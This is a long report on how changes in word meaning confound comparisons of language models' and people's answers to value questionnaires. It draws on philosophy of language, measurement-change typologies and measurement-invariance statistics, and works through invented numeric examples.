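# Semantic drift as a confound in measuring an AI system's values across time and communities

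## Value questionnaires, word meaning and the comparison problem

A value questionnaire is a fixed set of questions whose scored answers researchers use to infer what a respondent considers important or right. Psychologists and survey organisations wrote the best-known ones for people. Researchers now also give them to language models, AI systems that produce text by predicting the next word, and compare scores between models, between languages, or between a model and a national population. These comparisons assume that the words in the questions mean the same thing to every respondent.

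A reader in 1880 would most likely have taken the statement "a discriminating person is to be admired", an example invented for this report, as praise of good judgment, while a reader today could easily take it as a defence of prejudice. The favourable sense is older. Grammarphobia's *Is it bad to discriminate?* (2014), drawing on the Oxford English Dictionary, dates the sense "discerning", applied to people, to the mid-1600s, and the *American Dictionary of the English Language* (1828) defines *discriminating* as "able to make nice distinctions; as a discriminating mind". The unfavourable sense was in use by 1865, when an abolitionist newspaper cited by Grammarphobia wrote of "ungodly, discriminating laws". Merriam-Webster still lists both "discerning, judicious" and "discriminatory" under *discriminating*, so what changed is probably which sense comes to mind first.

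Suppose the two readers share the same values, and both admire good judgment and despise prejudice. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree), the reader of 1880 answers 4. The modern reader, taking the word in its other sense, answers 1. A researcher who has only the numbers will record a three-point gap in values where there is none. The researcher can also miss a real difference. If the modern reader despises prejudice but takes the word in its older sense, and the reader of 1880 thinks prejudice is proper, both may answer 4.

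Semantic drift is a difference in what a word means between two periods, communities or languages. Researchers use questionnaires to measure a latent trait, such as the weight a respondent gives to good judgment. They can't observe the trait directly, but the questions, or items, are supposed to reflect it. A confound is something other than the trait that also differs between the groups and changes the score. Drift is a confound in any comparison where it affects the meaning of the items, although philosophers have long disputed whether a change of meaning can always be clearly separated from a change of opinion.

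### Four questionnaires

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz sorts human values into ten kinds, including tradition, power and hedonism. Each item in his Portrait Values Questionnaire describes a person, and respondents rate how similar that person is to them on a six-step scale from "Very much like me" to "Not like me at all". *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* notes that the 21-item version is also the Human Values Scale of the European Social Survey, a cross-national survey that has run every two years since 2002. One of its two hedonism items describes someone who finds a good time important and likes to "spoil" himself or herself. The scale's documentation at GESIS, a German social science institute, includes eighteen footnotes that clarify particular words in the items. For example, "spoil" should not have a strongly negative connotation of self-indulgence,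 and "exciting" should suggest exhilaration more than danger. The designers evidently expected people to read these words in more than one way, but a language model given only the items lacks these clarifications.

The World Values Survey has asked people in many countries since 1981 whether "most people can be trusted" or one must be very careful in dealing with others. Even with only two possible answers, the number assigned to each is a convention. IHSN's catalogue entry for the *World Values Survey* (2024) codes trust as 1 and caution as 2, while QoG's *Most people can be trusted*, a variable in a compilation of the same survey's data, reverses these codes.

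Moral foundations theory, in its original form, traces moral judgment to five concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Graham, Haidt and Nosek's *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (2008) measures each with six items. Half of the items ask how relevant some consideration is to judging right and wrong, and half ask for agreement with a statement, such as the purity item "Chastity is an important and valuable virtue." Two extra items, one about whether somebody was good at math, serve only to catch people who are not paying attention.

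The Political Compass is an online test of political position. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) treat it as typical of how researchers examine language models. The test has 62 one-sentence propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents choose strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree, with no neutral option. A weighted sum of the answers places them on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian.

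### From an item to a score

To give a value questionnaire to a language model, a researcher has to write the prompt that presents the questions and decide which outputs count as choosing each answer, whereas a person reads the question and ticks a box.

In the template that Röttger and colleagues use, the prompt (the text the model receives) has up to four parts: a question asking for an opinion, the proposition, the list of options, and an instruction to pick one. The researcher also chooses how to present the whole questionnaire, and Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues (2025) distinguish three ways in *QSTN*, a software package for such experiments: each item in a fresh conversation, the items one after another in the same conversation, or all of them in a single prompt. When items share a conversation or prompt, earlier ones become context for later ones and can affect how the model interprets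 a word. For example, it may interpret "discriminating person" as someone prejudiced after ten questions about civil rights, but as someone with good taste after ten about wine.

Next comes the extraction of an answer. One method never lets the model write anything. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and the researcher simply looks up the tokens that label the options. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, take the logarithm of the probability, $\ell_a$, for each option $a$, exponentiate it and divide by the total over all options $b$:

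$$D(a) = \frac{e^{\ell_a}}{\sum_b e^{\ell_b}}$$

Suppose the model gives the labels 1 to 4 probabilities of 0.40, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05, with the remaining 0.20 spread over tokens that are not answers. Dividing each label's probability by their total, 0.80, gives a distribution of 0.50, 0.25, 0.19 and 0.06. A researcher who keeps only the most likely option records a 1, while one who averages over the distribution records about 1.8.

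Other methods have the model produce text. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compares several of them. In a restricted method, the software blocks every output except the valid options, or makes the model state a probability for each. In an open method, the model replies freely, and a second step uses a model (in that study, the same model) to sort the reply into one of the options. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) describes a technique in which the model writes thirty sampled answers at once as a string of digits. Some replies fit no option. Röttger and colleagues apply a string-matching rule to multiple-choice replies, which counts a reply as valid if it mentions exactly one option and invalid if it opens with "I'm sorry". Researchers also reverse or shuffle the options to detect response bias, a tendency to choose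 one end of a scale or one labelled option regardless of the item's content.

When scores on the Schwartz scale are centred, a single drifted word can change a respondent's scores for all ten values. GESIS recommends inverting the answers so that 6 means "Very much like me", averaging the items for each value, and then centring, which means subtracting the respondent's mean over all 21 items. Centring removes differences in how people use the scale. A respondent who answers 5 and 4 on the two hedonism items and has an overall mean of 4.0 gets a hedonism score of 4.5 − 4.0 = +0.5, so hedonism matters more to this respondent than values do on average. Suppose "spoil" then takes on a harsher sense, and the 5 becomes a 3 even though the respondent loves pleasure as much as before. The hedonism average drops to 3.5, the overall mean to about 3.9, and the centred score to about −0.4, which puts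 hedonism below average. The centred scores for the other nine values each rise by about 0.1, though nobody reads their items differently.

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire adds up six answers from 0 to 5 for each foundation, so the same two-step slip would move a total by 2 points out of 30. The trust measure is a single question, with no other answers to reduce the effect of an error, so a respondent who interprets "most people" differently may end up in the other category.

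### What "the AI's values" can refer to

People may use an AI's "values" to mean only the answers it gives, such as the fact that this model, with this prompt, chose "agree". Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) use roughly this meaning in *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*. They gave the Political Compass test to models that had been told to adopt various personas, and they treat the resulting positions as "interaction-dependent behavioral outputs", not as measurements of a fixed property. Semantic drift cannot make a claim about such an answer false, because the model chose "agree" however it interpreted the words. Drift becomes a problem when someone compares that answer with another and attributes the difference to values.

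More often people mean a stable disposition behind the answers, one that would show up again under different wording or in a different task. Psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement, calls this a latent trait. Attributing one to a model doesn't require assuming that the model has an inner life. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, uses "construct" for systematic patterns in a model's responses and explicitly makes no claim about an underlying psychological state. But two models with the same disposition towards good judgment may still give opposite answers if they take "discriminating" in different senses. Drift does most harm to claims about dispositions, because researchers hope to infer the disposition from the answers.

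In a third use, researchers give a model a description of a person or group and ask it to predict their answers. Ahnert and colleagues, for example, tell it "You are a political scientist predicting responses" and supply the characteristics of a real survey participant. They distinguish this from evaluating the model itself. A good simulation matches the human answers, so a model simulating an American of 1880 should interpret "discriminating" as that American would have. If it interprets the word in a modern sense, drift has produced a bad simulation, and the score is not evidence about the model's own disposition or about the opinions of 1880.

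### Four comparisons and three points of entry

Drift can enter through the wording of the item, through the respondent's reading of it, or through the scorer's reading of the answer.

Wording changes whenever somebody translates or revises a questionnaire. The European Social Survey is replacing its 21 items with 20 new ones from its twelfth round (2025–26). In *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes*, Sommer, Dorer and colleagues (2025) compare the two versions and warn that their scores are not directly comparable. One conformity item used to describe someone who believes that people should do what they are told and follow rules even when unobserved; now it describes someone for whom it is important "never to violate rules or regulations". Sometimes a revision is itself a response to drift. In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, Atari, Haidt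 and colleagues (2023) revised the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and divided fairness into equality and proportionality, the latter meaning reward according to contribution. Psychologists already called proportionality "equity", but Atari and colleagues explain that they avoid the word because it has recently come to mean equality of outcomes across groups, which is close to the opposite of what they wanted to measure.

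People can read an item differently even when its wording is unchanged, as with the two readers of "discriminating". Differences in context can cause this, as can differences in date. When interviewers tested the new European items with refugees in Germany, some refugees could not tell which state was meant in an item about a strong state that defends its citizens. Sommer and colleagues report that the translators' notes now specify the country where the respondent lives.

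Free-text answers need a scorer. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*, define value measurement as a function that takes a list of values and data about a respondent and returns a weight for each value. In their method the function is largely a language model, which judges whether a passage bears on a value and, if so, computes the weight as the probability that the passage supports the value minus the probability that it opposes it. They list the ability to handle historical text as one of the method's advantages. Yet a scorer trained on the prose of a much later century might read "discriminating" as "prejudiced" in an 1880 letter that praises a magistrate's discriminating mind, and give the writer a lower weight for equality.

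Researchers and auditors make four kinds of comparison, and these points of entry matter differently in each:

- Models of different eras. A historical language model is one trained only, or further trained, on texts written before a chosen date or within one period. A researcher can give it and a current model identical items, so the risk lies in the reading, and in the scoring too if the answers are free text.
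- One model addressed in different dialects or languages. Here the researcher has to change the wording, and the model may also associate the new wording with different surroundings.
- Successive versions of one model. The items stay fixed and only a few years separate the training texts, which sounds safe. "Equity" suggests that a few years can be enough for some words. If the scorer is itself a model and its developer updates it in the meantime, the scoring moves as well.
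- A model against human groups. Ye, Jin and colleagues raise the question of construct equivalence, that is, whether "values" means the same thing for a language model as for a person. The procedure often differs too, since the human ticks a box while the model's free reply passes through a classifier, and any drift at the scoring step then affects one side of the comparison only.

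## When a changed answer is a changed value and when it is a changed word

Someone who has only the two readers' scores for the "discriminating person" statement can't tell whether the readers differ in values or in vocabulary. The example generalises to an argument with four premises:

1. A difference in answers shows a difference in values only if both respondents answered the same question.
2. Which question a respondent answers depends on what the words mean to that respondent.
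3. Words mean different things in different periods and communities.
4. Nothing independent of the answers settles what the words mean.

It follows that a researcher cannot tell from the answers alone whether the values changed or the meanings of the words did. This conclusion needs only a weaker version of premise 4, that the answers don't settle the meanings by themselves. The full premise makes the problem permanent, because a researcher looking for the meanings would find only more answers to interpret.

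### Whether both respondents answered the same question

Premise 1 is too strong if taken literally. If one thermometer shows 68 degrees Fahrenheit and another shows 20 degrees Celsius, anyone who knows the conversion can tell that the temperature is the same. Likewise, a researcher can compare respondents' answers to different questions if they know how the questions differ, but with semantic drift they usually don't.

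Premise 2 conflicts with a common view in the philosophy of language, on which a word's meaning depends on the speaker's community rather than on what the speaker has in mind. In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher Chalmers tests this view with a puzzle from William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. James said that whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on the sense of "go round". Chalmers then supposes that the two people arguing about it both defer to their community, which uses the phrase in only one sense. In that case they mean the same thing, and one of them is wrong. By the same reasoning, a modern respondent who misreads a word has still answered the same question as everyone else.

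Chalmers still counts the squirrel dispute as verbal. On his account, a dispute over a sentence is verbal when the parties disagree about the meaning of some expression in it and the dispute arises wholly because of that disagreement. This suggests revising premise 2 to concern what respondents *take* the words to mean, whether or not they are right. Deference wouldn't make a comparison between periods valid in any case, since a reader in 1880 who defers to the community defers to the English of 1880.

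Chalmers's account also allows for disputes that are only partly verbal, and for verbal agreement, in which two people accept the same sentence because they understand it differently. Most real comparisons of values probably involve a mix of verbal and substantive differences.

Dictionaries are enough to establish premise 3 for particular words, but not to settle how far the differences can go. Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argued that nobody could have grounds for saying that another language or period has concepts wholly unlike our own. He pointed out that Benjamin Lee Whorf, who thought the Hopi language embodied a metaphysics alien to English, used English to convey what Hopi sentences mean. People can make sense of a local failure of translation because the translation around it succeeds. Similarly, a researcher can notice that one word on a questionnaire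 has drifted when the other items look normal, but if every word had drifted, the researcher would have no reason to think the respondent was talking about values at all.

### Whether anything besides the answers settles the meaning

W. V. O. Quine gave the most radical case for premise 4. He imagined a linguist among people whose language nobody has ever translated. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". Further tests fit this translation, since the speaker assents to "gavagai?" when a rabbit is in sight and dissents otherwise. But wherever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached rabbit parts and a brief stage in a rabbit's life, and pointing at one means pointing at them all. The linguist could ask whether this is the same gavagai as that one, but would first have to translate "the same". If the phrase used actually means "a stage of the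 same animal", the replies will fit "rabbit stage" just as well.

Quine concluded that two translation manuals could each fit everything the speakers are disposed to say and yet give incompatible translations of the same sentences. He held that there is no fact about which manual is right, so more evidence would not settle the question. He also thought that there is least room for such conflicts in sentences tied closely to what people can see, such as remarks about rabbits, and more room in sentences further from observation. Chastity can't be seen the way a rabbit can, so value items like it presumably leave a good deal of room for incompatible translations.

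If Quine is right, though, his argument is too broad to single out drift. He thought that even when we share a language with our neighbours, we take their words at face value because doing so works, although the evidence allows other interpretations. Comparing the values of two sisters would then face the same problem as comparing values in 1880 with values today. And if no fact settles what a respondent means, there may also be no fact about whether the word or the value changed. Some comparisons would then have no answer, rather than an answer the researcher missed by overlooking drift as a confound.

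Davidson drew a more useful lesson from the same problem. Whether a speaker holds a sentence true depends both on what the sentence means to the speaker and on what the speaker believes. An interpreter who knows only which sentences the speaker accepts is like someone trying to work out two numbers from their sum. Davidson's solution is to hold the speaker's beliefs roughly fixed. The interpreter assumes that the speaker is right about most things, works out what the words mean on that assumption, and only then identifies particular disagreements. Philosophers call this the principle of charity, and Davidson thought it was impossible to understand anyone without it.

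His example is a friend who watches a ketch sail by and says, "Look at that handsome yawl." The two boats differ in the position of a small mast. The friend may have misjudged where the mast is, but if he has good eyesight and a clear view, he more plausibly uses "yawl" in an unusual way. Suppose the reader of 1880 admires "discriminating" people in a diary that also condemns a magistrate for treating the poor unfairly. Taking "discriminating" to mean "prejudiced" would make the diarist inconsistent, while the older sense would not.

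The principle of charity is harder to justify when the subject is values. A researcher who assumes that people in 1880 mostly shared our values has assumed an answer to the question being studied, and may choose translations that hide real differences. Davidson would reply that charity is meant to make meaningful disagreement possible, not to eliminate it, and that it leaves room for differences the interpreter can explain. A cautious researcher could apply charity only to matters outside the study, such as what magistrates do or which acts cause pain, and use those to establish what the words mean before comparing values.

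A defender of premise 4 can still object that diaries, definitions and follow-up questions also consist of words, each of which may have drifted. That is true, but to keep reading "discriminating" as "prejudiced", the researcher would also have to find unusual senses for "judicious", "taste" and "unfair", and each new reinterpretation makes the first less plausible. Premise 4 is therefore too strong as a guide to research. Other evidence does bear on meaning, although it never rules out every other reading. Davidson concedes that when other people think differently from us, no general principle or appeal to evidence can force us to locate the difference in their beliefs rather than their concepts.

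### Barring the disputed word

Chalmers's method of elimination tests whether a dispute is verbal without requiring anyone to define the disputed word. The parties stop using the word and look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that they still disagree about, where that disagreement is part of the original one. If they find one, the dispute was not wholly verbal, and if they can't, it probably was.

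He contrasts two cases. Two people who argue over whether O. J. Simpson is a murderer can give up the word "murderer" and still disagree about whether he attacked his ex-wife with a knife. Two people who argue over whether Pluto is a planet may find, once they give up the word "planet", that they disagree only about how astronomers should talk.

For the "discriminating person" statement, the researcher could replace "discriminating" with each of its senses, asking both readers whether they admire someone who tells good work from bad and whether they admire someone who treats people worse because of their race. The two readers in the original example would give the same answers to both questions, so their three-point gap came entirely from the word's meaning. The test can also reveal a difference in values that drift has hidden, since a reader in 1880 who approved of racial prejudice would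 answer the question about race differently.

Chalmers presents this as a heuristic. If the replacement sentence also contains a doubtful word, the parties have to bar that word too and try again. In most disputes they eventually reach wording that both sides understand the same way. The important exception is a word so basic that no other words in the language can replace it.

### Thin words and Moral Twin Earth

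Philosophers call words such as "good", "right" and "wrong" thin because they evaluate something but barely describe it. Thick words, such as "cruel" and "chaste", both evaluate and describe.

*Troubles on moral twin earth* (Horgan and Timmons, 1992) uses a thought experiment about thin words to challenge one version of moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts. This version treats moral facts as natural facts, so it has to explain how the word "right" comes to refer to some natural property. One suggestion, which *Moral Twin Earth* (2011) uses to set out the argument, is that "right" refers to whatever property of actions causally regulates our practices of praise and blame. If people on Earth praise acts because they maximise happiness, then "right" refers to maximising happiness.

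Horgan and Timmons imagine another planet, Moral Twin Earth, whose people are much like us, except that a different property regulates their praise and blame, such as obedience to certain duties whatever the consequences. On the realist's account, their word "right" refers to that property. So when an Earthling says that lying to save a life is right and a Twin Earthling says that it isn't, both may be speaking the truth, because they are talking about different properties. Horgan and Timmons expect us to find this unbelievable, since the two seem to disagree about morality.

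They modelled their case on an earlier one by Hilary Putnam, in which people on a distant planet use "water" for a liquid that looks and tastes like ours but has a different chemical composition. In Putnam's case, it seems natural to say that the word means something different there and that the two groups don't disagree. According to *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, which defends the realist, the objection is essentially that causal theories of reference suit proper names and words for natural kinds, but not moral terms.

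On a questionnaire, a thin word such as "wrong" can keep its meaning while people change almost everything they apply it to. If a respondent in 1880 says that divorce is wrong and a respondent today says that it isn't, we would naturally conclude that they disagree about divorce. The word's meaning would change if its role changed. For example, speakers who call a guitar solo "wicked" are using the word as praise, but they have not come to approve of wickedness.

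Not everyone accepts the intuition. Geirsson (2005), in *Moral Twin-Earth and Semantic Moral Realism*, holds that Horgan and Timmons's argument fails, although he too thinks this version of realism is untenable. In *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*, Horgan and Timmons answer another critic, Jorn Sonderholm, who had tried to debunk the intuitions behind the argument. The strongest reply to the argument seems to be that people can disagree without sharing a meaning. The Earthling would tell the lie and the Twin Earthling would forbid it, so they conflict whatever their words refer to. If so, the thought experiment fails to show that the two words have the same meaning. This hardly matters for measuring values, because a conflict over what to do is a difference in values on either theory of the words.

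Chalmers reaches a similar view of thin words with a different argument. Suppose a follower of Kant and a consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, disagree about which acts are right. If they agree not to use "right", they can restate the dispute with "ought", but that is practically the same word. If they give up "ought" as well, they soon cannot state their disagreement at all, though it still seems real. Chalmers says that they have reached bedrock. If two people give up a word like "planet" and find nothing left to dispute, that is evidence that their dispute was verbal, but the same result with "ought" may only mean that they have no other words for their disagreement.

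He also thinks that charity gives the wrong result for basic concepts. Two communities may apply a basic concept in very different ways and still share it, but an interpreter who tries to minimise error will conclude that they mean different things. Some philosophers would agree with the interpreter. Chalmers notes that moral subjectivists may regard moral disputes between people who agree on all the other facts as verbal, depending on whose preferences are at issue. On that view, many of the differences that surveys of values were designed to find would be differences of meaning rather than values.

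### Thick words

The two kinds of change are much harder to tell apart with "cruel" and "chaste". A parent in 1880 might say that caning a child is not cruel, and a parent today might say that it is, even though they agree on how much it hurts and what it is meant to achieve. Their different answers could mean that the meaning of "cruel" has widened or that the value has changed.

One view is that every thick word is a description with an evaluation attached. "Cruel" might mean "causing suffering without minding it", plus condemnation. The researcher can then ask separately whether each parent applies the description to caning and whether each condemns acts that fit it. Critics reply that no neutral description picks out exactly the right acts. A dentist causes suffering without being cruel, so the definition has to say something like "needless suffering", and people who disagree about caning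 will disagree about whether the suffering is needless. These critics conclude that people can't work out what counts as cruel unless they share, or at least imagine, the concern behind the word.

The barred-word test is the best answer to the critics because it doesn't require a definition. The researcher drops the word "cruel" and asks whether parents should cane their children. If the parent of 1880 says yes and the parent of today says no, their values differ, even if the meaning of "cruel" has also changed. If both say no, but the earlier parent calls only people who enjoy inflicting pain "cruel", they differ only in how they use the word.

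The critics can respond that the new question measures something else. The original item was supposed to measure concern about cruelty, but a parent who opposes caning because it doesn't work, or because it is undignified, gives the same answer to "should parents cane?" as one who is horrified by cruelty. Chalmers discusses opponents who deny that moral vocabulary has a most basic level and see only a web of related words, each explained using others. If they are right, replacing "cruel" with "wrong" doesn't make the question more basic. This seems a reasonable worry about measuring specific values, but a less persuasive reason to doubt that parents who answer the new question differently disagree about caning.

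It can also be unclear whether the word or the value changed first. Chalmers's definition of a verbal dispute requires the disagreement about meaning to explain the disagreement about cases, and he admits that an opponent could reverse the order or deny that either comes first. Perhaps people began to call caning cruel because they had come to condemn it. The changed word would then be a result of the changed value, and a researcher who adjusts the scores for the change in meaning would remove part of the change in values that the study was meant to detect. The same uncertainty affects concept creep, psychologists' name for the gradual widening in meaning of words such as "abuse". Some drift in thick words may therefore be evidence of a change in values, not simply a confound.

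### Alpha, beta and gamma change

Organisational researchers faced a practical version of this problem in the 1970s, when they gave employees the same survey before and after a training programme. Golembiewski, Billingsley and Yeager distinguished three ways in which the answers could change. *Comparison of Three Techniques to Assess Group-Level Beta and Gamma Change* (Schmitt, Pulakos and Lieblein, 1984) reproduces their definitions. Alpha change is a change in the level of the thing measured, while the measuring instrument and the concept stay constant. In beta change the level also changes, but respondents have recalibrated part of the scale. Gamma change is "a redefinition or reconceptualization of some domain".

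*The Measurement and Control of Beta Change* (Bedeian, Armenakis and Gibson, 1980) gives plainer definitions. Beta change occurs when a respondent rates some behaviour 2 on one occasion and identical behaviour 3 on the next. Gamma change occurs when, for example, employees understand "peer leadership" differently after the programme has taught them about leadership. Any change left after a researcher has ruled out these two is alpha change.

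The purity item "Chastity is an important and valuable virtue" can illustrate all three. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), a language model trained only on texts from before 1900 answers 4 and a current model answers 2. Each row of this table describes a case that would produce those two answers.

| Kind of change | What "chastity" means to the models | Importance they give it | How they use the scale |
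|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | No sex outside marriage, for both | Lower for the current model | Alike |
| Beta | No sex outside marriage, for both | Equal | The current model answers two points lower for the same strength of agreement |
| Gamma | No sex outside marriage for the older model, no sex at all for the current one | Equal for each practice | Alike |

Only the alpha row contains a difference in values. The beta row could arise if the current model's developer had trained it to sound guarded on contested moral questions. In the gamma row, both models value faithfulness in marriage and neither places much value on lifelong abstinence. A researcher could discover this by barring the word "chastity" and asking about each practice separately.

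Beta change is the thermometer case again, so a conversion can correct it. Bedeian and colleagues estimate one for each respondent by fitting a straight line,

$$Y' = a + bX,$$

where $X$ is a score on the first scale and $Y'$ is its equivalent on the second. In the beta row $a$ is −2 and $b$ is 1, so the older model's 4 converts to 2 and the difference vanishes. If the scale had shifted by only one point, the 4 would convert to 3. The remaining gap between 3 and 2 would then be alpha change, provided the researcher had ruled out gamma change.

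To estimate the line, a researcher needs something that stays fixed while the scale moves. Bedeian and colleagues ask respondents on both occasions to rate the actual and ideal states of their workplace, and they fit the line to the ideal ratings. They say that ideal ratings cannot, by definition, show alpha change, because someone whose ideal has changed has reconceived what is being rated. That convention may be reasonable for workplace surveys, but a value item asks only about the respondent's ideals. Every real change in how much people value chastity would therefore count as gamma change, and a questionnaire could never find that values had changed. Terborg (1982) criticized the method on other grounds, concluding in *On the Measurement and Control of Beta Change* that it can lead to serious problems of interpretation.

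Other techniques avoid the ideal ratings or use them differently, and their results don't always agree. Schmitt and colleagues applied three of them to 110 psychology students who rated their instructor twice, with the course's first exam as the event that might change their views. The first technique, which compares actual with ideal ratings, showed little change of any kind, apart from a possible gamma change on a scale of student interest. For the second, students rated the course again at the end of the study as they had seen it at the start. This showed alpha change on student interest and course organisation, and beta change on student interest. The third, which compares the statistical structure of the answers on the two occasions, gave results reasonably close to those of the second.

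Golembiewski and Billingsley, creators of the typology, defended it against critics in *Measuring Change in OD Panel Designs* (1980), but Schmitt and colleagues quote their admission that they could not specify what would count as beta change under their original statistical procedure.

Retrospective ratings cannot compare respondents from different centuries, because nobody can ask a reader from 1880 to look back from today. A researcher also cannot ask a model trained on old texts to recall an earlier opinion from the standpoint of a different, current model. The structural technique requires only one ordinary set of answers from each side, so it is the most promising of the three for comparisons across eras.

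## Measurement invariance and what it permits

Schmitt and colleagues compared the statistical structure of students' ratings on two occasions. To do the same for two eras or communities, a researcher needs a model of how answers depend on the latent trait, and the usual choice is a factor model. For respondent $i$ in group $g$ answering item $j$, it is

$$y_{ijg} = \tau_{jg} + \lambda_{jg}\,\eta_{ig} + \varepsilon_{ijg}$$

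Here $y$ is the number the respondent ticks and $\eta$ (eta) is the latent trait, for instance how much weight the respondent gives to parental authority. The intercept $\tau$ (tau) is the expected answer from someone whose trait is zero, so it reflects how easy the item is to agree with. The loading $\lambda$ (lambda) is how much the expected answer rises when the trait rises by one unit, and an item with a loading near zero has little to do with the trait. The error $\varepsilon$ covers everything else that affects the answer, such as a slip of the pen, and averages zero. A latent trait has no natural zero or unit, so researchers choose them, typically by giving one group a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

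The subscript $g$ lets the model represent drift, because a group that reads a word differently can have its own intercept and loading for that item, even if every group gets the same wording. Researchers estimate loadings from the way answers to different items vary together across respondents, so they need many respondents in each group, and one language model that fills in the questionnaire once provides only a single set of answers.

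*Position* (2025), a paper that argues against evaluating AI systems with tests designed for humans, takes its definition of measurement invariance from Meredith, who published it in 1993. In the notation used here, the condition is

$$F(y \mid \eta, g) = F(y \mid \eta)$$

where $F$ is the distribution of answers. Once a researcher knows a respondent's trait, learning the respondent's group adds nothing to the prediction of the answers. Two groups can satisfy this condition and still have very different average answers, because they may differ in the trait itself.

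### Three levels of invariance

In practice, researchers test weaker conditions one after another. *Measurement invariance in the social sciences* (Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues, 2022) lists what each condition permits. The last column of this table adds the kind of drift that would violate each condition.

| Level | What the groups must share | What a researcher may compare | Drift that breaks it |
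|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | The same items reflect the same trait | Only the structure itself | A word moves to a sense that has nothing to do with the trait |
| Metric | Also the loadings | Associations, such as how steeply the trait rises with age | A word becomes ambiguous or vague, so answers depend less on the trait |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Average levels of the trait | A word becomes milder or harsher, so people with the same trait agree more or less readily |

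The "discriminating person" item could fail at any level, depending on how much the word's meaning has changed. Suppose the item belongs to a scale that measures regard for good judgment. If every modern reader takes "discriminating" to mean "prejudiced", the item no longer reflects that trait and configural invariance fails. If only half of them do, and their answers are unrelated to the trait, the average loading drops by half, say from 0.8 to 0.4, which breaks metric invariance. A change that keeps the word's meaning but weakens the praise would affect only the intercept, which breaks scalar invariance.

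Metric invariance alone doesn't justify comparing averages. Two tape measures may both be marked in true inches even though one is missing its first three inches. Either tape gives the correct difference in height between two sisters, but measuring each sister with a different tape gives the wrong difference. Equal loadings correspond to equal inches, and equal intercepts to tapes that start at the same place.

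A further level, strict invariance, requires equal error variances. Leitgöb and colleagues note that most applied researchers skip it because it does not directly affect whether associations or averages are comparable.

### When one word drifts

Here is an example with invented numbers. Four items measure respect for parental authority on a scale from 1 to 6. Each has an intercept of 3.0 and a loading of 0.8, and the average respondent has a latent trait of 0.5 in both an earlier and a later era. The expected answer to every item in the earlier era is

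$$3.0 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 3.4$$

One item is "It is terrible to disobey one's parents." Suppose "terrible" weakens from "terrifying" to "very bad" between the two eras. The later respondents respect parental authority exactly as much as the earlier ones, but the statement is now milder, so they agree with it more readily and the item's intercept rises to 3.6. Its mean becomes $3.6 + 0.4 = 4.0$, while the means of the other three items stay at 3.4.

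The scale mean rises from 3.4 to 3.55. A researcher who assumes that the items have not changed will divide the 0.15 rise by the loading of 0.8 and report that the latent trait has risen by about 0.19. If the trait has a standard deviation of 1, a change in the meaning of one adjective has produced an apparent rise of almost a fifth of a standard deviation.

In this case a test of invariance can catch the error. If the intercepts were equal and the trait had really risen by 0.19, every item's mean would have risen by 0.15. Instead, three means stayed the same and the fourth rose by 0.6.

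### Testing for invariance

The standard test fits a series of nested models, each adding a restriction to the one before. The configural model lets each group have its own loadings and intercepts. The metric model forces the loadings to be equal, and the scalar model forces the intercepts to be equal as well. A restriction can never improve the fit to the observed averages and covariances, so the test measures how much worse each one makes it.

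Researchers used to judge whether a restriction worsened a model's fit too much with a chi-square test, which checks whether the loss of fit is larger than chance would explain. In very large samples, though, even trivial differences become significant, so many now look at the comparative fit index (CFI), which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much better a model fits than one in which the items are all uncorrelated. They accept the restriction if the CFI falls by no more than about 0.01. They often add two indices of misfit, the RMSEA, which should rise by no more than 0.015, and the SRMR, which should rise by no more than 0.030 when they test loadings and 0.010 when they test intercepts. *Structural Validity and Measurement Invariance of the Scale of Oral Health Outcomes*, a study of a questionnaire about young children's teeth, applies all of these cut-offs and notes that there is no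 consensus on which indices or values are best.

Passing an invariance test therefore means that any differences are too small to worsen the fit by a conventional amount. Such differences can add up when a researcher links many periods in a chain. Suppose the intercept of the "terrible" item rises by 0.06 in each of ten decades. Each comparison of neighbouring decades would probably pass, yet yield a spurious rise in the trait of about 0.019. Over the century, these rises add up to the same 0.19 as before. Comparing the first decade directly with the last would be much more likely to reveal the change in the item.

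### When every word drifts

All four items could also drift like the "terrible" item. Each might contain a strong word that has weakened, or the answer labels might have drifted, so that "strongly agree" now expresses milder agreement. All four intercepts would rise from 3.0 to 3.6 and all four means from 3.4 to 4.0, while the latent trait stayed at 0.5.

The scalar model, with every intercept still at 3.0, fits these data perfectly:

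$$3.0 + 0.8 \times 1.25 = 4.0$$

The model fits the later era's data by changing only the latent trait, to 1.25. The test passes, and the researcher concludes that respect for parental authority has risen by 0.75, an error four times as large as the one a single drifted word caused.

A larger sample would not help. If drift raises each intercept by its item's loading times some constant $c$, then

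$$(\tau_j + \lambda_j c) + \lambda_j \eta = \tau_j + \lambda_j(\eta + c)$$

The left side describes words that have drifted, and the right side describes people whose trait has risen by $c$. The two sides are equal for every respondent and every item, so both explanations predict the same distribution of individual answers. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) state the same result for yes-or-no items in *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items*, and add that this shift is the only ambiguity in their model when there are at least three items and the groups are large enough.

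Similarly, a change in all the loadings can look like a change in the trait. If every loading drops from 0.8 to 0.4, the answers look the same as if the loadings had stayed at 0.8 while the trait's mean fell from 0.5 to 0.25 and respondents differed half as much on the trait.

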